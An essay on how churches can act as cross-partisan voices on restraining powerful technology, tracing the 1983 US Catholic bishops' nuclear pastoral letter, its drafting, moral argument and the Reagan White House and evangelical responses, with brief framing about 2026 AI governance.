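# Religious Institutions as Cross-Partisan Voices on Nuclear Weapons and AI

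## What does it mean for a cause to belong to a party, and how could churches prevent it?

American religious bodies have twice taken a prominent stand on how far their country should go with a powerful technology. In May 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops published *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that condemned most uses of nuclear weapons and called for a halt to the arms race. Ronald Reagan, the Republican president at the time, was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and he carried 49 states the following year. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, made artificial intelligence the subject of his first encyclical. Evangelical leaders meanwhile pressed another Republican president, Donald Trump, to govern AI. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith, and white evangelicals in the United States vote mostly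 Republican.

When people ask the government to restrain a technology, half the country may see the request as coming from the other party. Churches seem well placed to avoid this because they have members in both parties and claim an authority older than either. Whether they succeed depends on how causes become associated with parties.

### How a cause gets a party label

Partisan coding occurs when people come to see a position as belonging to one party and then accept or reject it out of party loyalty. In a study described on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019), Democrats favored either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party endorsed. Republicans did the same with a preschool policy. Party endorsements had less influence once the researchers explained the policies' consequences, such as that a sales tax falls hardest on people with low incomes.

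A party label can also drive people away from a cause. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls on climate change with measures of news coverage. They linked statements by party leaders, especially Democrats, to the rise and fall of climate scepticism, including among Republicans, and tested whether the link was causal in an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They concluded that Republicans had reacted against the messengers. This is a problem for churches because a bishop can avoid partisan language and still lose Republican listeners because Democrats applaud him.

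Party influence has limits, though. For *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte prepared 70 real news articles about political proposals with and without the parties' positions and showed them to 12,177 Americans. The party positions had mostly modest effects on opinion. Party coding probably has the most effect when people know little about the question, as with the choice of tax, and a new technology starts out closer to that than to abortion.

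In these experiments, the parties supply a source cue, which is information about who holds a position. People use it as a shortcut in deciding whether to hold the position too. For example, a voter who has not read a ballot measure on school funding, but sees that the teachers' union supports it, will be pushed towards yes or no by her opinion of the union. Mondak (1993), in *Public opinion and heuristic processing of source cues*, treated such shortcuts as a way for busy citizens to reach sensible judgments without much study. A pope's name on a document can be a source cue, just as a party's can. The question is what happens when the two cues conflict.

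Believers whose party and church take opposite positions on the same question are under what political scientists call cross-pressure. Frank Pinner, in the encyclopedia article *Cross Pressure*, gave the example of a voter whose friends belong to one party and whose business associates belong to the other. He wrote that people in this position may lose interest and withdraw, commit more strongly to one side, or weigh the alternatives carefully and perhaps find a new answer. He thought it impossible to predict the response from the pressures alone. A church that contradicts a party hopes its members will weigh the question carefully, but they may instead withdraw or commit more strongly to one side.

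### Why a church might resist coding

American Catholics are split almost evenly between the two parties. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reported that 51% of Catholic respondents in a Pew Research Center survey from May 26 to June 1, 2026, identified with or leaned towards the Democrats and 45% towards the Republicans. *Which Shepherds to Follow?* (Kirk, 2025) described Catholics as one of the groups that have stayed relatively mixed politically while most others moved towards one party. A bishop who sounds like a party spokesman therefore risks offending close to half of his own people. That risk gives him a reason to be careful and his listeners some reason to believe him.

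A bishop's authority comes from outside politics. In 1983, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote that its members spoke as "pastors, not politicians" and that Church teaching set the content of their peacemaking. Nobody elected them, and no party can remove them. Still, this is the bishops' own account of themselves, and a Catholic who dislikes their conclusion can doubt it.

The Catholic Church opposes abortion, which suits Republicans, and supports anti-poverty programmes, immigrants' rights and environmental protection, which suits Democrats. Laura Antkowiak, Levi Allen and Geoffrey Layman studied Catholics who accept both sets of positions, known as "seamless garment" Catholics after a phrase for the idea that all life deserves the same protection. These Catholics make up just under 9% of American Catholics, down from about 16% in the 1980s, according to the University of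 Notre Dame's summary of the findings, *With no political home, seamless garment Catholics still hold paramount importance*. So the Church's positions may cut across the parties, but most of its members' views do not. A Republican Catholic can accept the teaching on abortion and set aside the rest with little strain, and a Democratic one can do the reverse.

White evangelicals are not as evenly split between the parties, so their leaders would have to work differently. A Baptist pastor who asks a Republican president to restrain AI companies belongs to the president's coalition. That makes his request hard to dismiss as Democratic, but it also gives him more to lose if the president takes offence.

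### From a statement to a vote

For a religious statement to shift politics through public opinion, several things have to happen in order.

1. **Believers hear of it.** Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, noted that four years after the bishops' letter fewer than a third of Catholics volunteered that they were familiar with it. In the diocese of Richmond, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. Fame is no guarantee either: in Pew's 2026 survey 9% of US Catholics had never heard of Pope Leo, and 12% of those who seldom or never attend Mass.
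2. **They know who said it.** An argument can persuade people who have no idea where it came from, but then the church's authority has added nothing. Wald cited two studies in which knowing that the bishops were behind the 1983 message made people neither more nor less willing to accept it.
3. **They trust the speaker on the subject.** In the experiment for *Religious Group Cues and Citizen Policy Attitudes in the United States*, researchers set religious groups against each other on workplace protection for gay people, the condition of African Americans and government health insurance. The groups' positions mattered mainly for cultural attitudes. Missiles and AI models are some distance from that ground, so a church has first to convince people that the question is a moral one.
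4. **They change their view.** Catholics who already wanted fewer missiles, or tighter rules on AI, do not count as converts.
5. **They keep the new view when party leaders object.** Knowing something about the policy seems to help. Two large experiments in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort* showed that exposure to policy information weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. A church that explains its reasons may hold people better than one that relies on its name.
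6. **Politicians notice.** Antkowiak, Allen and Layman found that many seamless garment Catholics pick a candidate on the issues they care about most and then imagine that he agrees with them on the others. A voter who turns against the arms race and wrongly supposes that her senator has done so too gives the senator no reason to move.

A failure at any step stops the effect, and partial losses multiply. If, hypothetically, half of the remaining believers got through each of the first five steps, about 3 in 100 would end up with a lasting change of opinion. So a weak result in the polls may have little to do with the quality of the argument, because most of the audience may never have heard it.

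The chain also suggests that churches have been careless about getting their message to parishioners. The bishops wrote a long and careful letter but left its distribution largely to chance. In a 1989 survey that Wald cited, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had received guidance from clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour.

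### Three tests of success

Success could mean at least three things here, and each calls for its own evidence.

One test of whether a cause is becoming partisan is how opinion changes among believers in each party. Those in the party that resists restraint should move towards it, or at least not move away. An average across all believers can hide a growing divide between the parties. If support for restraint rose by 20 points among Democratic Catholics and fell by 10 among Republican ones, support among Catholics as a whole would rise by about 6 points, given Pew's 51–45 split, but the cause would be more partisan than before.

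Another measure is how politicians in each party vote, which bills they sponsor, and what they say when it hurts them politically. When a Democrat quotes the bishops against a Republican president, it shows little about whether the cause crosses party lines, but it shows more when a Republican does so. Politicians can also change position without any change in voters' opinions, because a bishop may lobby a senator directly and the senator may act on a guess about Catholic voters.

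The last test is whether both sides still trust the speaker. A church may win an argument about missiles but lose the attention of Republicans, which would make its next intervention less effective. A church can also pass this test by being too vague to offend anyone, but it then fails the other two.

### Who can speak for whom

Newspapers write that "the Catholic Church" or "evangelicals" have called for something. The authority behind such a headline varies a great deal.

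The Holy See, made up of the pope and the central government of the Catholic Church in Rome, speaks for the Church worldwide. Popes often present their more important teaching in an encyclical, a letter to the whole Church. Because a pope is addressing Catholics everywhere, he seldom tells one country which bill to pass.

That job falls to each country's conference of bishops. From 1966, the bishops in the United States worked through two bodies, according to *We Promote the Common Good Which the Church Offers Humankind*, by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). The National Conference of Catholic Bishops (NCCB) handled the Church's own affairs, and the United States Catholic Conference, whose committees included lay people, dealt with wider social questions. The two merged into the USCCB on July 1, 2001. The 1983 document was a pastoral letter, a teaching document from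 one or more bishops to the Catholics in their care.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops told readers of its letter that its statements were not all equally binding. The rule against attacking civilians was universally binding. The bishops' opposition to using nuclear weapons first was a prudential judgment, meaning the application of a moral principle to particular facts. Catholics owed such judgments serious attention but could reject them in good conscience. This distinction probably protects the bishops' standing with members who disagree, but it also gives any politician who disagrees a respectable reason not to follow them.

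John Paul II (1998) later tightened the procedure in *Apostolos suos*. A conference's doctrinal declaration now counts as authentic teaching only if the bishops approve it unanimously, or if two-thirds of the voting members approve it and the Holy See then confirms it. A committee cannot teach in the conference's name, so when the chairman of a USCCB committee writes to Congress about AI, Catholics may treat his letter as informed advice. The present pope has defended a role for the conferences, saying as a cardinal in October 2024 that each needs "a certain authority" to work out what doctrine means in its own circumstances (McLellan, 2024, *Synod deliberates on doctrinal authority of bishops' conferences*).

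Evangelicals have no pope or bishops' conference. The National Association of Evangelicals is a voluntary federation of denominations, congregations and other organisations. Its officers and board speak for the association, but evangelicals have no duty to agree with them. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, does not belong to it.

The Southern Baptist Convention says it "is not a church" and has no power to discipline members of any local congregation. It states its views mainly through resolutions passed at an annual meeting by church representatives called messengers. According to The Gospel Coalition's *What You Should Know About SBC Resolutions*, a resolution binds no congregation and expresses only the views of the messengers present that year. Outsiders tend to overlook these limits. In 1998, when Bill Clinton was president, the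 messengers passed a resolution on the moral character of public officials. Critics have since quoted it to accuse the convention of changing its position, and defenders have replied that the resolution never bound anyone.

### What restraint means in each case

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, here with nuclear weapons. Both superpowers relied on it in 1983. For it to be stable, each side needs weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither gains by striking first.

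Randall Forsberg, who had an MIT doctorate in military policy and arms control, developed the nuclear freeze proposal in 1980. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and left the harder task of reductions for later. It did not require either side to give up deterrence. The magazine Southern Exposure reported in 1982 that up to a million people had marched in New York that June and that 17 state legislatures and 276 city councils had endorsed some form of the freeze. Congress narrowly defeated it that year after heavy lobbying from Reagan, so the idea had a partisan opponent before the bishops finished writing. The bishops asked for a halt to "testing, production and deployment", the same three things Forsberg had listed, but tried to avoid association with a party by adding that nobody should identify their recommendation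 with any specific political initiative.

AI has no single proposal of that kind. Proposals for restraint range from ordinary regulation, such as safety tests before release or rules on how employers and police may use AI systems, to a halt on superintelligence, meaning a ban on building systems that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including the United States, to choose between packages of rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents strongly supported regulation, generally put safety ahead of innovation, and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. A church that asks for some form of regulation can therefore expect some existing public support, but a halt is a much larger request.

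The American debate over AI also involves federal preemption, in which a national law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Preemption can come with strict national standards or with almost none, in which case it removes restraints without replacing them. It also divides people along unusual lines, since a Republican who wants more AI and fewer rules may still object to the federal government overriding his state's legislature.

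## What did the US Catholic bishops say about nuclear weapons in 1983?

In their 1983 letter, the bishops said that nobody may ever use nuclear weapons against civilians and that no country should be the first to use them. A country could keep such weapons to deter an attack, but only while it worked towards disarmament. The bishops wrote three drafts over two and a half years, and the press followed them closely, so Americans could see the positions change.

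### How the bishops wrote it

Much of the letter's argument predates the Reagan administration. In 1976, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, the bishops wrote that it was wrong to attack civilians and wrong to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence. Three years later Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia spoke for them in the Senate in favour of an arms treaty signed by Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the bishops then held that even the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong. They would tolerate possession as the lesser evil while negotiations moved towards phasing the weapons out. If that hope disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession too.

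The bishops authorised a new letter in November 1980, the month Reagan won the presidency. Time reported that his campaign rhetoric had alarmed many of them, so politics played some part in the timing. It also reported that a senior Vatican official thought many American bishops felt they had spoken out against the Vietnam War too late, in 1971, and were now making up for it.

Archbishop John Roach, the president of the conference, chose a committee of five men whose views covered the range of opinion among the bishops. Joseph Bernardin, soon to be archbishop of Chicago, was the chairman and had a reputation for working out compromises. Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit led the American branch of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement with strong pacifist leanings. John O'Connor had served 27 years as a Navy chaplain and held the rank of rear admiral. "We were at opposite ends of the spectrum,"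 Gumbleton later told The Catholic Register. The other two members, Daniel Reilly and George Fulcher, were moderates.

The committee heard from Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, who had run the Defense Department under presidents of different parties, and met Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary. It also heard from theologians, arms control specialists and Gene Sharp, a scholar of non-violent resistance. Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, was its principal consultant. The committee originally listed its experts in an appendix. The Criterion's *Bishops approve pastoral* (1983) reported that the bishops dropped the appendix from the final letter because Bernardin thought it was no longer necessary.

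The first draft of the bishops' letter, of June 1982, allowed nuclear retaliation only against military targets. By November the committee had removed that exception, Time reported, because the bishops had decided any nuclear exchange would grow into all-out war. That month 276 bishops debated the second draft in Washington in front of television cameras. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York wanted more about defence against aggression and more realism about Communism. Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap the document, while Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle favoured unilateral American disarmament. Only four bishops voted against meeting again in Chicago in May to finish the letter.

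On January 18 and 19, 1983, American representatives discussed the draft at the Vatican with European bishops and Holy See officials. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, the pope advised the committee to separate official Church teaching from its practical application. He also wanted the letter to state that the Soviet Union did not accept the Church's moral authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* reports that Bernardin said afterwards that the two sides agreed on principles and differed only over how to apply them.

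The American bishops approved the final text on May 3, 1983, by 238 votes to 9. Hannan announced that he would preach against it. Under the rule John Paul II introduced in 1998, any doctrinal declaration in the letter would have needed Rome's confirmation because of those nine votes.

### "Halt", "curb" and "halt" again

The second draft called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons. Nuclear freeze campaigners also wanted a halt, and the draft came out just before an election in which eight of the nine states voting on a freeze supported it. Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* admired the bishops' timing, while *Catholic Bishops Plunge into Politics*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, criticized them for it. Neither article offered evidence that the draft had changed any votes.

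The committee changed "halt" to "curb" in the third draft, released on April 6, 1983. *First use condemned in third pastoral draft* (Lackey, 1983) described this as a subtle shift away from the freeze. Education Week (1983) reported that Bernardin said the committee had made the letter more "flexible" to take account of some conservative clergy and the Reagan administration, which had been lobbying the bishops for months. A month later in Chicago, the full body of bishops restored "halt". Christianity Today took this as proof that they had not given in to the White House.

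By then the choice of verb had become partisan. Readers took "curb" as a concession to Reagan and "halt" as a rebuff, although both meant restraint on new weapons. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops tried to avoid a partisan reading in an endnote to the final letter. The bishops repeated that they were not backing any particular political initiative, and added that they did not want anyone to use their words against one either. But they had restored "halt," the freeze campaign's word, a month after dropping it, so few readers can have missed the association.

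### The moral argument

The bishops worked from the just war tradition, the body of Christian thought on when a country may go to war and how it may fight. The tradition starts with a presumption against war but holds that nations have a right and a duty to defend themselves. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops addressed both Catholics and the general public, and its arguments to the public relied on moral rules that the bishops believed anyone could reach by reason. A reader could therefore follow most of the case against nuclear war without sharing their faith.

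The bishops' first rule was that nobody may deliberately attack civilians, even in retaliation. If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, it would still be wrong for the United States to destroy Soviet ones, because the people living there were not responsible for what their government had done. No Christian could rightfully carry out an order to do so. When the bishops asked the administration whether it had such plans, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". The bishops accepted that this satisfied the rule, at least in principle.

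Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military target can still be wrong if it kills too many bystanders. Official assurances did little to show that the American war plan met this rule. The bishops' advisers told them that the plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Administration officials conceded that a large exchange might kill almost as many people as a direct attack on cities. The bishops concluded that accurate targeting and good intentions could not make such a plan moral. They wrote that it would be perverse to excuse the "indirect" killing of a million people because they happened to live near an important target.

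The bishops questioned whether a nuclear war could stay small, with only a few weapons used against remote bases. They asked whether leaders would know enough during an exchange to keep it limited, whether commanders could go on choosing targets carefully, and whether computers might fail. They quoted Harold Brown, who had written while defence secretary that both sides would probably lose control. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who believed a nuclear war could stay limited, though they did not claim to have settled the technical debate.

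This step is a forecast that no war had tested, but the argument does not require escalation to be certain. If a small strike has a serious chance of leading to the destruction of whole societies, the person who orders it is risking millions of other people's lives.

The bishops rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, however small. This contradicted the policy of NATO, the American-led military alliance, which kept open the option of using nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops recognised that the alliance could not change overnight and asked it to build up other defences as it moved towards a pledge of no first use. They reluctantly admitted that the cost of stronger conventional forces might be justified if it reduced the risk of nuclear war, although the same letter condemned the arms race for taking money from the poor.

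On deterrence they followed John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that it could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, though not as an end in itself. The bishops turned this into three conditions:

- The weapons may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans to fight a long nuclear war or to "prevail" in one are unacceptable.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack but may not seek superiority.
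- Citizens and governments must judge each new weapon or change of strategy by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

These conditions led the bishops to oppose new weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos but were themselves vulnerable to attack, because such weapons make most sense for a country that plans to strike first. In November Time had reported that the second draft criticised the MX, the new land-based missile that Reagan wanted. In the final letter the bishops kept the objection but did not say themselves which missiles it covered. They wrote in an endnote that "several experts" would put the MX and the Pershing II, a missile intended for Europe, in this category.

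The bishops also asked for deep cuts in both superpowers' arsenals, a complete ban on nuclear tests and the removal of nuclear weapons from places where an advancing army might overrun them. They said the United States could take limited steps on its own for a fixed period and abandon them if the Soviet Union failed to respond, but they did not ask it to disarm alone. They took as their model John F. Kennedy's 1963 decision to forgo further nuclear testing, which opened the way to a partial test ban treaty.

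### Can a country threaten what it may never do?

The bishops raised this question in the letter but did not fully answer it. They forbade any intention to kill innocent people as part of deterrence and doubted that any use of nuclear weapons could be moral, yet they accepted keeping the weapons. During the drafting, William O'Brien, a political scientist at Georgetown University, was quoted in Time as objecting that deterrence will not work "without credible intention to carry out the deterrent threat".

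The bishops never flatly prohibited every possible retaliation against an isolated military target, so a government could sincerely intend that much and still deter an enemy, who could not be sure it would stop there. But the bishops had already explained why they thought such a strike would not stay limited. The committee had also removed the explicit permission for it after the first draft, so it is hard to say what a Catholic missile officer is supposed to be ready to do.

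Opponents of deterrence also found the letter incoherent. Some bishops wanted to condemn the policy outright because it had not led to substantial disarmament, and they feared that governments would cite a conditional approval to justify building more weapons. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops answered that a complete condemnation would require highly technical judgments about hypothetical events. That is a weak reply, since the conference had relied on just such a judgment to reject first use. Its reading of the pope offered a better one. In the conference's view, he was weighing the danger of war against the freedom of nations that a stronger neighbour might threaten. That reasoning could justify treating deterrence and first use differently, because a country that renounces first use keeps some protection against nuclear attack, which it may lose if it gives up its deterrent.

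The fullest reply from the right was *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age* by Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher. It grew out of a meeting of Catholic laity and clergy in January 1982, and more than 200 people received a draft for comment, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*. The text in Crisis Magazine responds to the bishops' second draft and covers its topics in the same order.

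Novak argued that governments had a duty to maintain deterrence because they must defend the innocent. He saw the Soviet Union as an aggressive power that could not be trusted to keep agreements, and he believed no other means of holding it back was available. In his view, giving up the deterrent would endanger liberty without any assurance of preventing nuclear war. He therefore thought the bishops' critics on the left should have compared deterrence with the alternatives rather than with an ideal.

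Novak responded to the problem of intention by distinguishing two intentions behind deterrence. The "fundamental" intention, he wrote, is that nobody should ever use the weapons. He compared it to that of a policeman, who carries a gun, as a burglar or murderer might, but hopes never to fire it and will do so only within the law. This intention depends on a "secondary" one, a real readiness to use the weapons if necessary. A country that kept them without that readiness would have only "an inert weapon backed up by a public lie", and an enemy might test it. He added that a democracy that votes the money, builds the missiles and trains the crews has already formed an intention as a society, whatever its citizens privately feel.

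This explains what keeps a threat credible more clearly than anything in the bishops' letter. But the comparison with a policeman fails when the threat is against cities. A policeman may threaten to shoot a gunman but not the gunman's children, even if threatening the children would work better. Novak favoured combining threats against Soviet forces with threats against the things Soviet society valued, and he acknowledged that the latter held civilians hostage. He answered that the moral choice is the one that prevents the greater evil. The bishops held that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, and facts about Soviet missiles could not settle that moral disagreement.

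They also disagreed about facts. Novak argued that the United States had already tried a freeze, holding its bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines at fixed limits from 1968 while the Soviet Union went on building for fourteen years. But those limits covered launchers, and the United States meanwhile fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each. In any case, the bishops were asking for a verified halt by both sides, and one country's restraint cannot show whether that would work. Novak's objection to a pledge of no first use was closer to the bishops' position than it looks. He called the pledge divisive and destabilising until Europe had an adequate conventional defence, which he wanted the alliance to pay for. The bishops wanted the same defence but wanted the pledge to advance alongside it.

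### What bound Catholics and what did not

In the letter, proportionality and the rule about civilians were binding principles. The rejection of first use, the doubts about limited war, and the call for a halt were prudential judgments that depended on disputed facts, so Catholics were free to disagree with them. The letter therefore had the least authority on the questions closest to legislation.

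The Reagan administration said that it already accepted the rule against targeting civilians. It disagreed with the bishops mostly about first use, new missiles and the freeze, and Catholics were free to side with the president on those issues. Its position was harder to reconcile with the principle of proportionality. Officials had told the committee that they were prepared to retaliate on a massive scale if necessary, and the bishops believed that some such retaliation would be plainly disproportionate. Still, a Catholic could support most of Reagan's nuclear policy without rejecting any belief the Church required.

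The distinction helped the bishops agree. Time's *The Bishops Stand Firm* reported that the committee voted unanimously, despite some reservations, to send its third draft to the other bishops. O'Connor and Gumbleton probably could not have signed a document that required one view of missile policy. The distinction also gave the bishops an answer to critics who accused them of dictating to voters. Gumbleton described the letter to Time as "a guide to conscience", in contrast to an older style in which bishops announced the answer.

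The bishops' critics used the same freedom. The article on Schlafly's website called the letter a political document and said that individual Catholics were not bound by the bishops' political beliefs. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops largely agreed with the second point. It had also warned peace activists not to present their own conclusions as obligatory, and had complained of people at the other extreme who would put almost no limits on using nuclear weapons in self-defence. The bishops seem to have knowingly accepted that a rule allowing both hawks and pacifists to sign the letter would also allow parishioners to set it aside.

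### Abortion and the arms race

Roe v. Wade, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion, had drawn the bishops into political campaigning. Time reported that the ruling also led them to think about other threats to life, above all the arms race. Bernardin told the magazine that anyone who opposed abortion as the unjust taking of life could not "remain indifferent to nuclear warfare". Roach went further at the November 1982 meeting and called the two issues inseparable, according to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982).

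The final letter contains a passage on abortion aimed partly at the bishops' allies in the peace movement. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote that millions of people joined the bishops in opposing nuclear war, but many of these people disagreed with them about abortion. The bishops asked how a society that allowed the killing of the unborn could feel proper revulsion at the killing of civilians in war. They distinguished the two, arguing that a just war may cause unintended deaths that are tragic but proportionate, while abortion is a direct attack on innocent life, which nothing can justify.

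In December 1983 Bernardin, by then a cardinal, developed this into a "consistent ethic of life" in a lecture at Fordham University in New York. He connected abortion and nuclear war with capital punishment and the care of the dying, and argued that people who defend life before birth must also support the poor, the hungry and the immigrant. He said that each question needed its own moral analysis, but that a society that lost respect for life in one area would find it harder to keep in the others.

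Neither party shared the bishops' positions on both abortion and nuclear weapons. In 1984 the Republican platform supported a constitutional amendment against abortion and Reagan's military build-up, while the Democratic platform supported abortion rights and a nuclear freeze. Bernardin could therefore tell Time that the bishops had not taken "a leftward swing". A politician from either party who quoted the bishops on one issue risked having an opponent quote them on the other.

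The bishops did not give equal authority to their positions on abortion and the arms race, however. They said that nothing could justify abortion but that Catholics could disagree about halting the arms race. A Catholic Republican could point to that difference and say that he was following the stricter teaching. A Catholic Democrat who supported legal abortion had no such defence in the letter, though many Catholics agreed with her. Surveys that Time cited in 1982 found that 44% of Catholics thought the law should allow abortion for social reasons such as a family's poverty.

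## How did the Reagan White House and evangelical leaders respond?

The White House avoided a public quarrel with the bishops. Officials courted Catholic audiences, sent an envoy to the pope and said they agreed with the letter. They also sought support from evangelicals, but evangelical leaders disagreed among themselves about the arms race, and the National Association of Evangelicals refused to take a side.

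### Why Reagan's staff worried

Catholics had traditionally voted Democratic, and in 1980 Reagan beat Jimmy Carter among them by only 47% to 46%. His staff used the abbreviation ECBC for the "ethnic Catholic Blue Collars" who had moved towards him. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses files from Reagan's presidential library to argue that the administration could lose these voters, and perhaps the 1984 election, if it lost the moral argument about the arms race.

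Some observers doubted that the bishops had much influence. Eugene Kennedy, a psychologist and former priest, told Time that "you can't deliver a Catholic vote on anything any more". But the magazine reported that both the White House and the freeze campaign expected the bishops to become a potent force.

In April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, advised his superiors not to ridicule supporters of a nuclear freeze, because their beliefs might have deep moral roots. He expected clergy and churchgoers to give the campaign moral authority. He thought officials could reduce the campaign's influence but would find it very difficult to "totally neutralize" it.

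### The approach to Catholics

That same month Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic at the Education Department, sent a memo to James Baker, the White House chief of staff. Melady wrote that Reagan's Catholic opponents were "orchestrating a campaign" to set the administration against the pope and the Church. He urged the White House to "seize the peace initiative" and prove that its policy was the moral one for a great power facing an aggressive, atheistic enemy. He wanted the White House to compete with the bishops on moral grounds and did not propose telling them to keep out of politics.

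Reagan tried this in August 1982, when he spoke to Catholics in Hartford, Connecticut. He claimed to take "second place to none" in seeking peace through arms control, and he called the freeze campaign's ideas "obsolete" and "sterile". According to Maar, the audience applauded widely when he turned to abortion, school prayer and tax relief for parents of children in private schools. His defence of deterrence drew only mild applause, and a protester interrupted him to demand jobs for the poor and no more nuclear weapons. Applause is a crude measure, but it suggests that Reagan's Catholic supporters liked him mainly for reasons other than his nuclear policy.

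Vernon Walters, an ambassador at large and a devout Catholic, went to the Vatican unannounced to see John Paul II. Two conservative columnists, Rowland Evans and Robert Novak, wrote that he had gone to stop the bishops' "nuclear heresy", but the purpose of his visit is still disputed. An appeal to Rome would have made sense because Catholics who had to choose between the bishops and the pope would probably follow the pope. In January 1983, the pope advised the bishops to separate teaching from its application. This suited the White House, but it isn't evidence that Walters had asked for it.

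Some lay Catholics criticised the bishops more harshly than officials wished to. Michael Novak, who wrote the long reply to the letter, called them "war bishops" and joined the board of the American Catholic Committee, a group that opposed them on economic, social and foreign policy. In October 1982 the committee held a conference in Washington against the freeze, where the organisers deplored the "anti-Americanism of the Catholic left". Maar notes that several board members had ties to the administration. Those ties do not make them agents of the administration, since the meeting that led to Novak's reply took place three months before Melady wrote his memo.

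Other lay critics tried to portray the bishops' letter as partisan. *Catholic Bishops Plunge into Politics*, an article on Phyllis Schlafly's website, cited an open letter praising the bishops' statement, signed by Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and two other men who had worked for Democratic presidents. The article treated their support as confirmation that the statement was partisan. The bishops did not control who endorsed their statement, but a Republican who remembered McNamara from the Vietnam War had a reason to distrust the bishops before reading it.

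Officials stayed cordial and said they disagreed with nothing in the letter. They did agree with its rule against targeting civilians, but not with its position on first use or its call for a halt. The claim was still useful, because a Catholic Republican who thinks his president and his bishops agree feels no conflict between them and has no reason to reconsider. The peace activist David Cortright, whom Maar quotes, thought that officials hoped to "obfuscate the issue" after failing to change the bishops' minds.

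Conservative Catholics made a related argument about the freeze. In Crisis Magazine's *Media Distortions*, a critic complained that newspapers were wrong to say the second draft endorsed Randall Forsberg's proposal, but acknowledged that 155 bishops had personally signed the proposal. The critic was right to distinguish the bishops' signatures from their conference's teaching, but few newspaper readers would have noticed the difference.

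Reagan was less polite about the freeze campaign, charging in November 1982 that "Soviet agents" had instigated it, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. The Reagan Library has a staff folder titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, a reference to covert Soviet operations to influence foreign opinion, with the subtitle "Nuclear Freeze and the Catholic Bishops". At least one staff member filed the bishops and active measures together, though the title does not prove that anyone suspected the bishops of helping Moscow.

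### The abortion memo

An unsigned memo dated December 12, 1982, contained the bluntest proposal. Its writer accused the bishops of dragging out their debate to keep the freeze "on page one" and turn Catholics against Reagan. The proposed solution, in capital letters, was "THE ABORTION ISSUE". The writer believed the bishops were divided over whether abortion or the freeze should come first, and warned that Reagan would lose still more Catholic votes in 1984 unless he used his opposition to abortion against them.

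Maar found the memo in the files of Morton Blackwell, a special assistant to the president who dealt with religious groups. It shows that someone with access to the White House proposed the tactic, but not that Reagan adopted it. Reagan had already won applause from Catholics in Hartford for his remarks on abortion four months earlier, so his later speeches on the subject can be explained without the memo.

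The proposal was shrewd because Catholics could accept it without changing their minds about nuclear weapons. They only had to rank the arms race below abortion, and the bishops' own distinction between binding teaching and prudential judgment made that easy. James Hitchcock, a contributing editor of the National Catholic Register, argued for this ranking, writing that "nobody has been killed in nuclear war since 1945", while abortions took place every minute. The bishops could answer that a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions at once, but that danger was harder to picture because it lay in the future.

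By October 1984 some bishops thought that abortion had crowded out discussion of nuclear weapons. Overman (1984), in *23 Bishops Urge Life Ethic Which Opposes Nuclear Arms*, reported that 23 of them complained two weeks before the election that the nuclear threat "is being neglected". The White House had wanted this shift in attention, but the bishops had also contributed to it by campaigning against abortion for a decade.

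### Graham and Falwell

Evangelicals had no bishops, and their two most famous preachers disagreed. Billy Graham, who had known Reagan for years, explained his change of mind in *A Change of Heart*, a 1979 interview with Michaelson and Wallis in the magazine Sojourners. He said conversations with foreign leaders, the influence of other Christians and a return to the Bible had persuaded him that the arms race was a moral question. He admitted he had at times "confused the kingdom of God with the American way of life". He thought the Senate should pass SALT II, the arms treaty then under debate, though he considered it a small step. He wished negotiators were already working on "SALT X", by which he meant the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

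On May 11, 1982, Graham took this message to a conference of religious leaders in Moscow. The text in *Graham's Mission to Moscow* is more cautious than his reputation at the time would suggest. He said he was neither a pacifist nor in favour of unilateral disarmament. He asked for balanced, verifiable reductions leading to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and urged all governments to respect the rights of believers. He also said that no nation was free of blame for the state of the world.

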